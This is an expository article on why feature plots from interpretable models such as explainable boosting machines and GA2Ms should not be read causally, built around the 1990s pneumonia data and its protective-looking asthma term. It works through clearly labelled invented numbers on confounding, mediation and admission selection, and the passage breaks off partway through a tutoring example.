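# Causal over-reading of feature plots from interpretable models

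## What a feature plot from an additive model shows

Many models that predict an outcome from a table of data come with graphs that show how the prediction varies with one input, or feature, at a time. A model of the risk of dying from pneumonia may have one graph for the patient's age and another for body temperature. A feature plot is any graph of a model's output, or part of it, against one feature. Causal over-reading means taking a feature plot to show what would happen to the outcome if somebody changed the feature. If a graph shows the predicted risk falling as the dose of a drug rises, a doctor cannot conclude from the graph alone that a higher dose would save anyone.

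The mistake is easy to make with additive models, whose prediction is a sum of separate functions of single features, sometimes with a few functions of feature pairs. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced them in the 1980s as generalized additive models, and newer fitting methods have made them competitive with opaque models. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) presented an open-source Python package of the same name that includes a widely used version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM). On census data about income, the EBM scored 0.928 on a measure of ranking accuracy where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This matched LightGBM, a strong but opaque method, and beat logistic regression, which scored 0.907. So on data of this kind, the readable model loses little accuracy. Its graphs together show the whole model, which readers can easily mistake for seeing how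 the outcome works.

### The sum and its scale

An additive model has the form

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $y$ is the outcome and $E[y]$ is its expected value for a case with features $x_1, x_2, \dots$. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, $E[y]$ is the probability of that outcome. The constant $\beta_0$ is the intercept. Each $f_j$, called a shape function, gives the amount that feature $x_j$ adds to the model's score, and its graph is that feature's plot. Logistic regression is the special case in which every $f_j$ is a straight line.

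The link function $g$ converts the expected outcome to the scale on which the terms add. If the outcome is a price, $g$ can leave it unchanged. If the expected outcome is a probability, a plain sum could fall below 0 or above 1, so the usual choice is the log-odds, $g(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which runs from minus infinity to plus infinity as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. A term's contribution in log-odds is called its risk score.

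Some effects depend on two features at once, and for these the model can take on pair terms:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

A GA2M is an additive model with selected pairwise interaction terms, each of which a reader can inspect as a heat map. Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted one to the records of pneumonia patients in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Their method first builds the best model from single features, then ranks every pair of features by how well the pair accounts for the remaining error. The 46 features gave 1,035 possible pairs, and the final model kept 10.

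The fitting procedure centres each curve so that its average over the training cases is zero. Some such convention is necessary because adding 5 to the whole age curve and subtracting 5 from the intercept would leave every prediction unchanged. The zero line on a feature plot therefore marks that average rather than the absence of an effect, and a negative score doesn't mean that a value protects anyone. Most of the pneumonia patients were between 60 and 90, and the age curve crosses zero at about 70. With the same underlying risks but younger patients, the curve would have crossed zero at a younger age.

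A program could likewise move part of the age curve into an age-and-cancer heat map without changing any prediction. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (Van Ness, Bosschieter and colleagues, 2023) describes purification, the step that determines this split in EBMs. It assigns whatever a feature contributes on its own to that feature's curve, leaving only the remainder in the pair term.

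### How an explainable boosting machine draws its curves

An EBM builds each curve out of a great many tiny decision trees, each of which looks at one feature. In outline:

1. Every curve starts flat at zero, and the intercept starts at a baseline fitted to the average outcome.
2. The program computes each training case's residual, the gap between the recorded outcome and the current prediction.
3. It fits a very small tree to the residuals using one feature, say age. A tree with two leaves picks a single cut, such as 67 years, and assigns one number to the ages below it and another to those above.
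4. It adds a small fraction of that tree to the age curve, recomputes the residuals and goes on to the next feature.
5. It cycles through the features many times, until the predictions on held-out cases stop improving, and then fits the pair terms in the same manner.

Each tree for a single-feature curve uses only one feature, so the trees for age add up to a staircase that depends on age alone. The small fraction in step 4 prevents a feature from getting all the credit just because it was fitted first. The program repeats the whole fit on different subsamples and averages the results. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the reference page for the regression version, lists defaults of two leaves, a fraction of 0.04 and 16 subsamples. According to the page, since February 2024 the program has also mixed in greedy steps, which depart from the strict rotation, and smoothed the curves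 in the early rounds. Either change can make the curves from the same data differ somewhat between older and newer releases.

The error bars on the plot come from the spread between subsamples. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) derives better-founded intervals and describes the underlying question as how much the prediction would change if someone collected a new dataset and retrained the model, which is a question about sampling noise. If a curve misleads about causes, more data of the same kind will shrink its error bars but leave it just as misleading.

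### Reading a curve in numbers

Each feature's fitted curve is a lookup table of scores. To predict, the model looks up the patient's score in each table, adds these scores to the intercept, and converts the total into a probability with $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\text{score}})$. About one in ten of the pneumonia patients died, which is odds of 1 to 9, so the baseline total score is $\ln(1/9)$, or about −2.2. Totals of −3, −2, −1 and 0 correspond to probabilities of 4.7%, 11.9%, 26.9% and 50%.

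A term of +1 multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.7. From the baseline, the odds go from 0.11 to 0.30 and the probability from 10% to 23%. People often mistakenly say that the term multiplies the *risk* by 2.7. That is nearly right when the outcome is rare, but a patient who starts at 50% goes only to 73%, about 1.5 times the original risk.

The age curve that Caruana and colleagues report is flat at −0.27 up to about age 50, reaches zero at 70, and then climbs to +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. The table below converts those scores for two imaginary patients, ignoring pair terms. The remaining features add up to zero for the first patient and +2 for the second, who is much sicker.

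| Age | Age term | Probability of death, other terms sum to 0 | Probability of death, other terms sum to +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 50 | −0.27 | 7.8% | 38.5% |
| 70 | 0.00 | 10.0% | 45.1% |
| 82 | +0.20 | 12.0% | 50.1% |
| 86 | +0.35 | 13.6% | 53.8% |

From the first row to the last, the log-odds rise by 0.62 in both columns, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9. The risk rises by about 6 percentage points for the first patient and 15 for the second. Because the same change in log-odds can mean different changes in risk, a writer who converts a feature plot to percentage points has to specify the patient.

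### Partial dependence and SHAP plots

Models that aren't sums have no shape functions to draw, and for these the usual graph is the partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001. To get its height at age 70, set every case's age to 70 in the data table, leave the other features as they were, run the model on all the altered rows and average the predictions. Then do the same for 71, and so on. In symbols, with $F$ for the model's output and $x_{-j}$ for all the features other than $j$,

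$$PD_j(v) = E_{x_{-j}}\left[F(v, x_{-j})\right]$$

If $F$ is the score of an additive model without pair terms, the average separates:

$$PD_j(v) = \beta_0 + f_j(v) + \sum_{k \neq j} E[f_k(x_k)] = \beta_0 + f_j(v)$$

The last sum is zero because each curve averages to zero. The partial dependence plot is therefore the shape function shifted up or down by a constant, so the two support the same conclusions.

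This works only on the scale on which the model adds its terms. Averaging probabilities instead of log-odds gives a curve that rises and falls in the same places but is flatter in some stretches and steeper in others. If the model has pair terms, the partial dependence of age also includes the average of every heat map that involves age. Van Ness and colleagues warn that the curves of an EBM with pair terms need not match its partial dependence plots. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proves that, for any model with independent features, the sum of the centred partial dependence curves is the best additive summary of the model in squared error. The sum misses only interactions, which no set of single-feature curves can capture.

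SHAP scatter plots are closely related. SHAP splits one prediction into a contribution for each feature plus the average prediction, and the scatter plot shows one feature's contributions across many cases. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) explains that in an additive model each contribution equals the centred $f_j$ at the case's value, so the dots lie exactly on the shape function. This no longer holds when the model has interactions. In the paper's heart-disease example, the dots for age rise while the model's prediction for one patient falls as age increases, because the contributions of other features also change with age. The rest of this section also applies to SHAP plots, with the added difficulty of interactions.

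### What the curve reports, and the question people ask of it

If two patients are aged 86 and 45 and match on every other feature in the model, the model's score for the older one is higher by $f(86) - f(45) = 0.62$, plus any difference from pair terms involving age. The curve shows how the model's score differs between cases that differ in this feature and match on the other features in the model. If the model also fits well, the recorded death rates of such patients will differ by about as much. This is a further claim, about the population behind the data, and researchers can test it on held-out cases.

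Caruana and colleagues point out that adding or removing features and retraining the model would change some of the remaining graphs, because the features are correlated. They also fitted a GA2M with 3,956 features to predict hospital readmission within 30 days, in which the age curve never rises above +0.03. The different outcome accounts for some of the contrast, but one of the reasons they give is that thousands of more specific variables had already explained what age would otherwise have been a proxy for.

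Now consider a feature that a doctor can do something about. In the pneumonia model, a very low diastolic blood pressure, between 20 and 50, adds as much as a full point to the score. Would a drug that raises the pressure improve the patient's chances? This is an interventional question. The usual notation, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, writes $do(x_j = a)$ for an action that sets the feature to $a$, and the question then concerns

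$$E[y \mid do(x_j = a)] - E[y \mid do(x_j = b)]$$

This compares the same patients under two courses of action, whereas the curve compares patients with low measured pressure to different patients with normal measured pressure. Low pressure may be a sign of an overwhelming infection, which the drug would not treat.

The wording used to describe feature plots contributes to causal over-reading. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, describes partial dependence as the average prediction the model would give "if feature X was set to a specific value for everyone".

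The guide's question is what the model would predict on average if every row of the data had the same value for that feature. Only the values in the data table change, not any patient's blood pressure. The guide states that the plots show association, not cause and effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects causal misreadings from published applied papers, such as the claim that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". It finds that no standard attribution method supports such claims without strong assumptions about how the data arose.

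Those assumptions concern the roles that other variables play, and three roles come up throughout the subject.

A *confounder* is a variable that influences both the feature and the outcome. Rain, for example, makes people carry umbrellas and also slows cars, so traffic is worse on days when many people carry umbrellas. If a model of traffic jams has no data on rain, its curve for umbrellas will rise, even though taking umbrellas away would not reduce traffic.

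A *mediator* is a variable through which the feature acts on the outcome. Setting an earlier alarm helps a commuter catch the train by getting them to the station sooner. Among commuters who reach the platform at the same minute, alarm time makes no difference, so its curve will be flat in a model that includes arrival time, even though setting an earlier alarm helps.

A *collider* is a variable that two others influence. For example, a car won't start if its battery is flat or its tank is empty, so whether it starts is a collider. Across all cars the two faults may be unrelated, but among cars that won't start, those with a full tank are more likely to have a flat battery. A model that predicts flat batteries from the fuel level and whether the car starts will therefore learn a positive association between fuel and flat batteries.

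An additive model adjusts for every feature it contains, whatever the feature's causal role. This makes a causal reading of the plot more reliable when the feature is a measured confounder but less reliable when it is a mediator or collider, so adding more features does not always help. The back-door condition addresses this problem by giving a rule for choosing which variables to hold fixed.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

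InterpretML's *EBM Internals* works through an EBM small enough to check by hand. The training data have three rows: Peru with the value 7 and outcome 450, Fiji with 8 and 550, and Peru with 9 and 350. The intercept is 450. The country table gives Fiji +84.55 and Peru −42.28, and the number table gives +42.28 for 7, +15.45 for 8 and −57.72 for 9. Adding the intercept to each row's two scores gives exactly the three outcomes, and these values are a complete explanation of the model. The plots show the same values, except for the scores for missing values, which InterpretML warns its graphs omit.

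We can't learn anything about Peru and Fiji from the first model's scores, because a second model reproduces the outcomes just as exactly while giving both countries a score of zero and the three numbers scores of 0, +100 and −100. The countries' scores differ by 127 in the first model and not at all in the second, and three rows aren't enough to determine which is closer to the truth. More data would help with this problem, but not with confounding.

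In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues show this by simulating customers who decide whether to renew a subscription. They wrote the code that generates the data, so they know every true effect. They trained a boosted-tree model on the data, and its SHAP plots show that customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and running into bugs makes renewal less likely. The upward slope comes from customers who need the product, so they use it heavily, report bugs and renew anyway. That need is a confounder and is not among the model's inputs.

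The plot accurately shows what the model learned, and customers who report bugs do tend to renew. A finance department can therefore use the model to forecast revenue, which Dillon and colleagues call a prediction task. They contrast this with a causal task, in which another team wants to know what to change so that more customers stay. If that team relied on the same plot, it would wrongly conclude that more bugs would improve retention. The pneumonia GA2M contains a more serious case, a curve on which asthma lowers the predicted risk of death.

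The simulation also has a mediator, customer interactions. One more sales call adds 0.035 to the log-odds of renewal directly and another 0.105 by increasing customer interactions, apart from its effect on the customer's need for the product. A model that holds customer interactions fixed leaves that 0.105 out of the curve for sales calls, so a manager who relied on the curve would undervalue the calls.

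Some curves track the true effect well. The one for the regional economy does because, in the simulation, the economy varies independently of everything else that affects renewal. But its plot looks no more trustworthy than the one for bug reports. The two differ in how the data came about, which one can learn only by asking people who know the business.

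## The 2015 pneumonia study and its warning

The pneumonia records are much older than the GA2M that Caruana and colleagues fitted to them. In the mid-1990s, researchers on the Cost-Effective HealthCare project, based at the University of Pittsburgh, tried many ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and doctors could safely treat the others at home with antibiotics.

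### The neural nets that the project rejected

The project's first dataset covered 14,199 adult inpatients treated for pneumonia at 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) presents a scoring rule, based on the same number of inpatients, that sorts pneumonia patients into five risk classes.

One of the methods was a program that learns if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example of a rule that predicts low risk if a patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen reading above 47.5. The project's doctors wanted about 99% of the patients labelled low-risk to survive. The team met this target by counting a missed death as 30 times worse than a false alarm. The resulting rules labelled 1,521 of the 4,352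 test patients low-risk, and 15 of those died.

Neural nets were the most accurate method overall, but their lead varied between comparisons. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on the 14,199 patients and found all their error rates within one percentage point of each other. The lead was larger on a second dataset, which Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, split into 1,601 training and 686 test patients. The best neural net had a ranking accuracy (AUC) of 0.863, against 0.774 for logistic regression. Part of that gap arose because logistic regression got worse with more training data. With 800 training patients, the two scores were 0.862 and 0.829. The rule learner reached 0.851 with the full training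 set, which was not significantly different statistically from the net's score. So the project lost less accuracy with readable methods than the largest gap suggests.

The rule learner also produced a surprising rule, that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team took this rule to the doctors. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia patients, but said the pattern was probably real because hospitals probably admitted patients with asthma immediately, sometimes to intensive care, and treated them aggressively.

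The logistic regression had learned the same thing, and the team assumed that the neural nets had too. Caruana and colleagues list several ways to deal with asthma in a neural net, such as removing the feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, so this problem alone would not have ruled out the nets. They worried more about patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment and do well, and a net that had learned this might recommend sending them home. Nobody could inspect the net to find out, so the project went ahead with logistic regression, where a person can see the weight on asthma and change it.

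### What the 2015 model found

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA2M to the records of the same 14,199 patients. Each record has 46 features, and 1,542 patients (10.86%) died. The team kept the split from the 1990s, with 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843, a random forest 0.846, and a boosting method 0.849. The additive model scored 0.854 without pair terms and 0.858 with them. These gaps are small, but the team no longer had to give up accuracy to use a model they could read.

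Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that all three lowered the predicted risk because these patients get care earlier and get more of it. They recommended further investigation before editing the terms.

The 2015 paper shows these terms only as small graphs. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, reanalysed the same data and reported numerical values. After adjustment for the other features, the odds of death were 20% lower with asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with chest pain. As risk scores, these are about −0.22, −0.20 and −0.36 or below. The asthma term is nearly as large as the −0.27 for being under 50. Lengerich and colleagues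 report that the estimates did not depend on the type of model or the fitting algorithm, so a quirk of one program is an unlikely explanation.

The chest pain term shows the risk of relying on column names. Caruana explains the term by saying that people with a history of chest pain presumably watch their breathing and already have doctors. But where the 2015 paper lists "history of chest pain", the variable list of Cooper and colleagues (1997) has pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing in that is often a symptom of the pneumonia itself. If that is what the column records, the term compares patients whose pneumonia causes this pain with patients whose pneumonia doesn't, and the explanation about existing doctors becomes much less plausible. Perhaps the pain brings people to hospital sooner. The 1997 list also has systolic blood pressure where the 2015 list has diastolic, so anyone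 explaining these curves should first find the original codebook.

### Why readable curves tempt people, and why they move

In Section 5.7 of the 2015 paper, "Correlation Does Not Imply Causation", Caruana and colleagues warn that their models show accurately how they reach their predictions, but that those predictions still rest on correlation. They admit that a causal reading is tempting because the models are intelligible. A neural net has no age curve to over-read, whereas a doctor looking at a GA2M can see that the score steps up at 67 and already knows things about people of that age that might account for it.

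Their main argument for caution is the one mentioned earlier, that a different list of features would change the graphs. A little algebra shows why. Suppose the score truly rises by $a$ for each unit of a feature $x$ and by $b$ for each unit of another feature $z$. Suppose also that $z$ is on average $c$ units higher for each extra unit of $x$. A linear model that has both features will give $x$ a slope of $a$. If someone drops $z$ and retrains, the slope of $x$ becomes

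$$a + bc$$

because $x$ now also stands in for $z$. If $a$ is 0.1, $b$ is −0.3 and $c$ is 1, the slope goes from +0.1 to −0.2. The patients are the same in both models, and both slopes are correct descriptions of a correlation. A reader who took either one for the effect of $x$ would need a reason to prefer that list of features.

The asthma term has this problem in an extreme form. One of the 46 features is the number of diseases a patient has, which Cooper and colleagues (1997) define as a count of ten listed conditions. Asthma is one of the ten, and the model also has a separate term for each of them. Suppose we subtract 0.1 per disease from the curve for the count and add 0.1 to each of the ten disease terms. A patient with three diseases loses 0.3 and gains 0.3, so no prediction changes, but an asthma term of −0.22 becomes −0.12. No amount of data can show which version is right, because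 both give the same predictions, and which one appears in the plot depends only on the fitting procedure.

The count also changes what the asthma term compares. If two patients have one disease each and only one of them has asthma, the other must have something else, such as cancer or heart failure. Asthma could look fairly harmless by comparison. This probably isn't the full explanation, since the rule from the 1990s had asthma as its only condition and did not hold the count fixed. Still, to get the model's full contrast between a patient with asthma alone and a patient with no disease, a reader has to add the step from zero to one on the count's curve to the asthma term.

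### Five explanations for the age curve

Caruana and colleagues name five possible explanations for a detail in a curve:

- overfitting
- correlation with other variables
- interaction with other variables
- correlation or interaction with variables that nobody measured
- a real phenomenon, such as retirement or a change of insurer

They apply the list to the jumps in the age curve and say they can't yet tell which explanation holds. The curve has a small jump at 67, another at about 86, and a drop above 100. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, sums up the drop on a slide as "Age 105 is safer than Age 95".

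The most likely explanation for the drop is overfitting, in which the curve follows accidents of the sample. Very few patients were 95 or older, and the error bars from 90 to 106 are wide enough to fit a flat line. The error bars are also fairly wide at 86, but they are tight around 67, so Caruana and colleagues think the jump there may be real. They suggest retraining on another sample to see whether the rise at 86 persists. Lengerich and colleagues have since fitted age curves to three decades of intensive-care records from one hospital system, and they describe jumps at 50, 55, 60 and 80. Those patients had many different illnesses, so this isn't a clean replication, but it doesn't support treating 67 or 86 as special ages.

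Correlation between age and other measured variables could shift the age curve at any age. For instance, the model's inputs include whether a patient came from a nursing home, which is more likely for old patients. The fitting procedure has to divide a high death rate between nursing-home residence and age. If the share of nursing-home patients rises steeply in the mid-80s, the fit could attribute part of the associated risk to age, which could look like a jump at 86.

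Interactions are harder to see. The GA2M's heat map for age and cancer shows that cancer goes with the highest risk in the youngest patients and less in older ones. But the model kept only ten pairs, and the effects of any interactions it left out are averaged into the single-feature curves. The logistic regression that Cooper and colleagues (1997) used on these patients had a term for age and gender. Suppose risk steps up at 67 for men only. An additive model without that pair would show a smaller step for everybody, which would be wrong for both sexes. The same omission could contribute to the drop above 100, where most of the patients are presumably women.

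The records also leave out factors that could affect the curve. They have no variable for retirement, which Caruana notes they should have had. The 46 features don't include whether the patient had an order not to resuscitate, although the project's second dataset records this. If such orders become much more common among patients in their late 80s, the curve will rise there even if the patients' bodies are no weaker. Caruana and colleagues also wonder whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently, perhaps without realising it. For the drop above 100, they mention genetic traits that help some people survive into old age. Someone who reaches 105 may always have been unusually robust. If so, the curve falls because frail people have already died, not because turning 105 makes anyone safer.

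The remaining possibility is that the jump reflects a real phenomenon. Many patients in the 1980s retired at about 65. Caruana and colleagues suggest that this could have changed how active they were, what insurance they had and how soon they went to a doctor, which matters because antibiotics work well against pneumonia if patients get them early. The insurance part fits poorly. Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, starts at 65 and ought to make care easier to get, so one would expect risk to fall at 65, not rise at 67. Retirement itself fits somewhat better, but it is also an unmeasured variable, so the last two explanations on the list overlap. Even if retirement does cause the jump, reducing the risk would mean changing what happens when people stop working, and the age curve contains no information about that.

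The jump at 67 is therefore a reasonable question for further study, the jump at 86 is a weaker one, and the drop above 100 probably means nothing. Caruana and colleagues claim little more for their models in general, describing them as a window that lets people raise questions, which then need further investigation and data analysis to answer.

### How a dangerous disease can look protective

The asthma result is stranger than a bump in the age curve, because doctors believe the opposite of what the model's asthma term suggests. An example with invented numbers shows how the doctors and the model can both be right. Suppose hospitals give pneumonia patients either ordinary or intensive care, with the following death rates.

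| Invented numbers | Asthmatic patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Die with ordinary care | 20% | 12% |
| Die with intensive care | 8% | 5% |
| Share who get intensive care | 90% | 10% |
| Die overall | 9.2% | 11.3% |

The last row is a weighted average of the first two. For asthmatics it is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 20% = 9.2%, and for the others it is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 12% = 11.3%. The odds of death are 0.101 for asthmatics and 0.127 for the others, a ratio of 0.80, which matches the 20% reduction that Lengerich and colleagues found in the real data. Yet asthmatics do worse at each level of care. Their odds of death are 1.8 times other patients' odds under ordinary care and 1.7 times under intensive care.

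Care is a mediator here, because asthma affects which care a patient gets and that care affects whether the patient survives. Asthma also makes pneumonia more dangerous independently of care. A model with no feature for care adds the two effects together, and in this example the benefit of the extra care outweighs the harm of the asthma. If asthmatics got intensive care as rarely as everyone else, 18.8% of them would die.

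Whether the negative asthma term is wrong depends on the decision it is used for, as with the model of subscription renewals. Caruana gives the example of an insurance company that wants to know how much money to set aside for patients who survive. The company should use the term as it stands, because hospitals will presumably keep treating asthmatics as they do now, in which case 9.2% is the right forecast.

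A hospital choosing whom to send home is in a different position, because its decision changes the care patients receive. Suppose it moves every group with a predicted risk below 10% out of intensive care. Asthmatics, at 9.2%, would be moved, and the other patients would not. Deaths among 1,000 asthmatics would rise from 92 to 200 if they still got ordinary hospital care, and might rise further if they were sent home. The hospital would be withdrawing intensive care from the patients who gain most from it, since intensive care lowers the death rate by 12 percentage points for asthmatics and by 7 for the others.

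Researchers on the project recognized the general problem before anyone plotted an asthma curve. Cooper and colleagues (1997) stated that using inpatient data for this purpose required assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino and colleagues made the same point and planned to check the assumption on data that included outpatients. In the invented example, the assumption fails badly for asthmatics, because their risk is low only while they get intensive care.

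### Is the intensive-care explanation true?

The example shows that intensive care could produce the pattern, but there is little published evidence on whether it did so in these hospitals.

In the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues state confidently that hospitals usually sent asthmatic pneumonia patients directly to intensive care, and that this worked so well that it brought their risk below the average. In Caruana's account two years later, the doctors only said "probably", and he gives a second reason, that asthmatics notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner. The introduction to a 2024 interview with Caruana in the North Carolina Medical Journal mentions early and high-quality care but not intensive care. The three explanations differ somewhat, and none of the accounts includes figures on where the asthmatic patients were sent.

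The 46 features cover a patient's history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray. None of them records intensive care or any other treatment, so they can't show whether more aggressive care explains the asthma term. Cooper and colleagues (1997) do not report the asthma rule or discuss the death rate of asthmatics. Lengerich and colleagues also attribute the asthma term to more aggressive care. They link some other odd curves to recorded treatments, but those curves are for blood tests such as creatinine and come from a different dataset.

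The second dataset is more promising because it includes outpatients and records both asthma and intensive care. However, Cooper and colleagues (2005) used it to predict a combined "dire outcome", which covers death, severe complications and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. They do not break down the results by asthma. Asthma is not among the variables they list for three of their final models (a set of 35 rules, a logistic regression with 102 variables and a simple Bayesian model with 46). With 1,601 training patients, asthma was therefore not a strong predictor in either direction. Extra care may have cancelled out extra danger, or asthma may have made little difference to begin with.

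In the same paper, 37 of the 686 test patients (about 5%) went to intensive care for one of the listed emergencies. Admissions as a precaution would add to that figure, but it is far below the 90% in the invented example.

Intensive care can explain the asthmatics' lower death rate only if enough of them received it. With the invented 20% death rate for asthmatics under ordinary care, intensive care would have to reach 44% of them to bring their overall death rate below the others' 11.3%, even if it saved every patient. If the death rate with ordinary care were only 13%, reaching 13% of asthmatics would be enough. The more dangerous asthma is, the more extra care it takes to hide the danger. This casts some doubt on the 2015 paper's claim that asthmatics have "much higher risk" without hospital care. Either a large share of asthmatics got intensive care, or asthma was only somewhat dangerous,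 or something other than intensive care was helping them too.

Later studies of other patients do not settle why asthmatics died less often, but one suggests that admission to intensive care may not be the whole explanation. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* followed intensive care patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 27 of 125 patients with stable asthma had died (21.6%), against 801 of 2,327 without asthma (34.4%). Because every patient was in intensive care, admission cannot explain this difference. These are raw death rates, however, and the asthmatics may have been younger or less ill. Among the 17 patients with an acute asthma attack, 6 died, about the same rate as in patients without asthma.

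Other comparisons found weaker associations. *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality* pooled seven studies with 10,136 COVID-19 patients and found an odds ratio of 0.87 for asthma, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 1.10. That interval includes both the 0.80 in the pneumonia data and 1, which would mean no association.

*A Retrospective Analysis of the Effects of Pneumonia*, a study from southwest Missouri, reports that 16.5% of pneumonia patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease died in hospital, compared with 18.6% of those without it. The difference is in the same direction as the GA2M's chronic lung disease term, but the intervals for the two rates overlap, and the rates are not adjusted for age or anything else.

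*Additive effects of coexisting respiratory comorbidities on overall or respiratory mortality* does not show whether asthmatics with pneumonia are worse off than other pneumonia patients, though it seems at first to show that they are. In that study, asthmatics who had pneumonia died at 1.56 times the rate of a comparison group without asthma. But that group was not made up of pneumonia patients, so the figure combines the danger of asthma with the danger of pneumonia.

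### The patients who never entered the data

Hospital admission decisions could also explain the asthma effect, even if asthmatics received the same treatment as other patients. The 14,199 patients were all inpatients, so the asthma term depends on whom the hospitals chose to admit. Doctors who regard asthma as a serious risk factor will probably admit an asthmatic with mild pneumonia and send home an equally ill patient without asthma. The admitted asthmatics then include many mild cases, which lowers their death rate.

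In another invented example, asthma has no effect on survival and everyone gets equally good care. Of 2,000 people with pneumonia, 1,000 have asthma and 1,000 don't. In each group, 500 people have a severe case and 16% of them die, while 500 have a mild case and 2% of them die. Hospitals admit everyone with a severe case, every asthmatic with a mild case, and half of the non-asthmatics with a mild case.

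| Invented numbers | Asthmatic patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases admitted (deaths) | 500 (80) | 500 (80) |
| Mild cases admitted (deaths) | 500 (10) | 250 (5) |
| Death rate among those admitted | 9.0% | 11.3% |

The odds ratio is 0.77, a slightly stronger "protective effect" than in the real data. Admission is a collider, in the terms of the previous section, because both asthma and severity influence it. Looking only at admitted patients therefore creates a correlation between the two.

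A good objection to this is that the GA2M adjusts for dozens of signs of severity. If it separated mild cases from severe ones perfectly, the asthma term in this example would be zero. Selection can therefore explain the real term only to the extent that admitting doctors saw something that the 46 features miss. That is plausible, since doctors notice how a patient looks and speaks, and the database often records normal and missing readings the same way.

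Adjusting for severity can also mislead. An asthmatic may have low blood oxygen because of narrowed airways that an inhaler can open. In another patient, the same reading may mean that the infection has filled much of a lung. If the model compares the two at equal blood oxygen, the asthmatic will look safer. Timing adds to the problem, because the records hold the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, and some of these may already reflect how quickly treatment began.

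These explanations lead to different advice. If intensive care was keeping asthmatics alive, sending them home because of the curve would kill some of them. In the selection example, an asthmatic with mild pneumonia has a 2% risk, the same as anyone else with a mild case, and could go home just as safely. The curve looks the same either way, so an explanation of a plot is a hypothesis, even when experienced doctors offer it and it makes immediate sense.

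Telling the two apart would require records that include patients treated at home and show what care each patient got. Researchers could then compare asthmatics with other patients at the same level of care, and check whether hospitals admitted asthmatics with milder illness. The project's second dataset has this information for 2,287 patients, but Cooper and colleagues (2005) did not publish the comparison.

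## Deciding which causal question a plot could answer

Before asking whether a feature plot shows an effect, a reader has to say which effect. A usable question specifies the feature, the intervention, the outcome and the population. "Does blood pressure matter?" is too vague to check. A more specific question is whether a drug that raises diastolic pressure would lower the chance of dying among adults in hospital with pneumonia whose diastolic pressure is below 50.

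Changing any of the four parts can change the answer. Intravenous fluids also raise blood pressure and might help more or less than the drug, but the pneumonia model has one column for blood pressure, regardless of its cause. An answer for inpatients may not hold for people treated at home. With asthma, one could ask what would happen if fewer people had it, or if hospitals treated asthmatics like everyone else. These questions have different answers because care mediates asthma's effect on the outcome.

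Some features, such as age, fail at this step because no intervention can change them. Nobody can make an 86-year-old patient 45, so the age curve can't describe the effect of doing so. A causal question about retirement would work, but the feature would then be retirement instead of age.

The next question is whether the model's other features are the right ones to hold fixed. Whoever built the model probably chose its features to predict well, but holding the others fixed may still be right for estimating the causal effect of one of them.

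### Partial dependence and the back-door formula

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that the partial dependence plot has the same formula as a standard method for computing causal effects without an experiment. With $x_C$ for all the features other than $x_j$, the partial dependence formula from the first section becomes

$$PD_j(v) = \int F(v, x_C)\, dP(x_C)$$

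Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment, published in 1993, is

$$E[y \mid do(x_j = v)] = \int E[y \mid x_j = v, x_C]\, dP(x_C)$$

Both integrals average over the population's distribution of $x_C$. The first averages the model's predictions, and the second averages the true expected outcomes, which a good model's predictions approximate. So if $x_C$ is a suitable set of variables to adjust for, the partial dependence plot estimates the effect of setting $x_j$ to $v$.

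To see what the averaging does, suppose a school has 1,000 pupils, and those who are behind are much more likely to get tutoring.

| Invented numbers | Behind (400 pupils) | On track (600 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils tutored | 300 | 100 |
| Pass rate with tutoring | 60% | 95% |
| Pass rate without tutoring | 50% | 90% |

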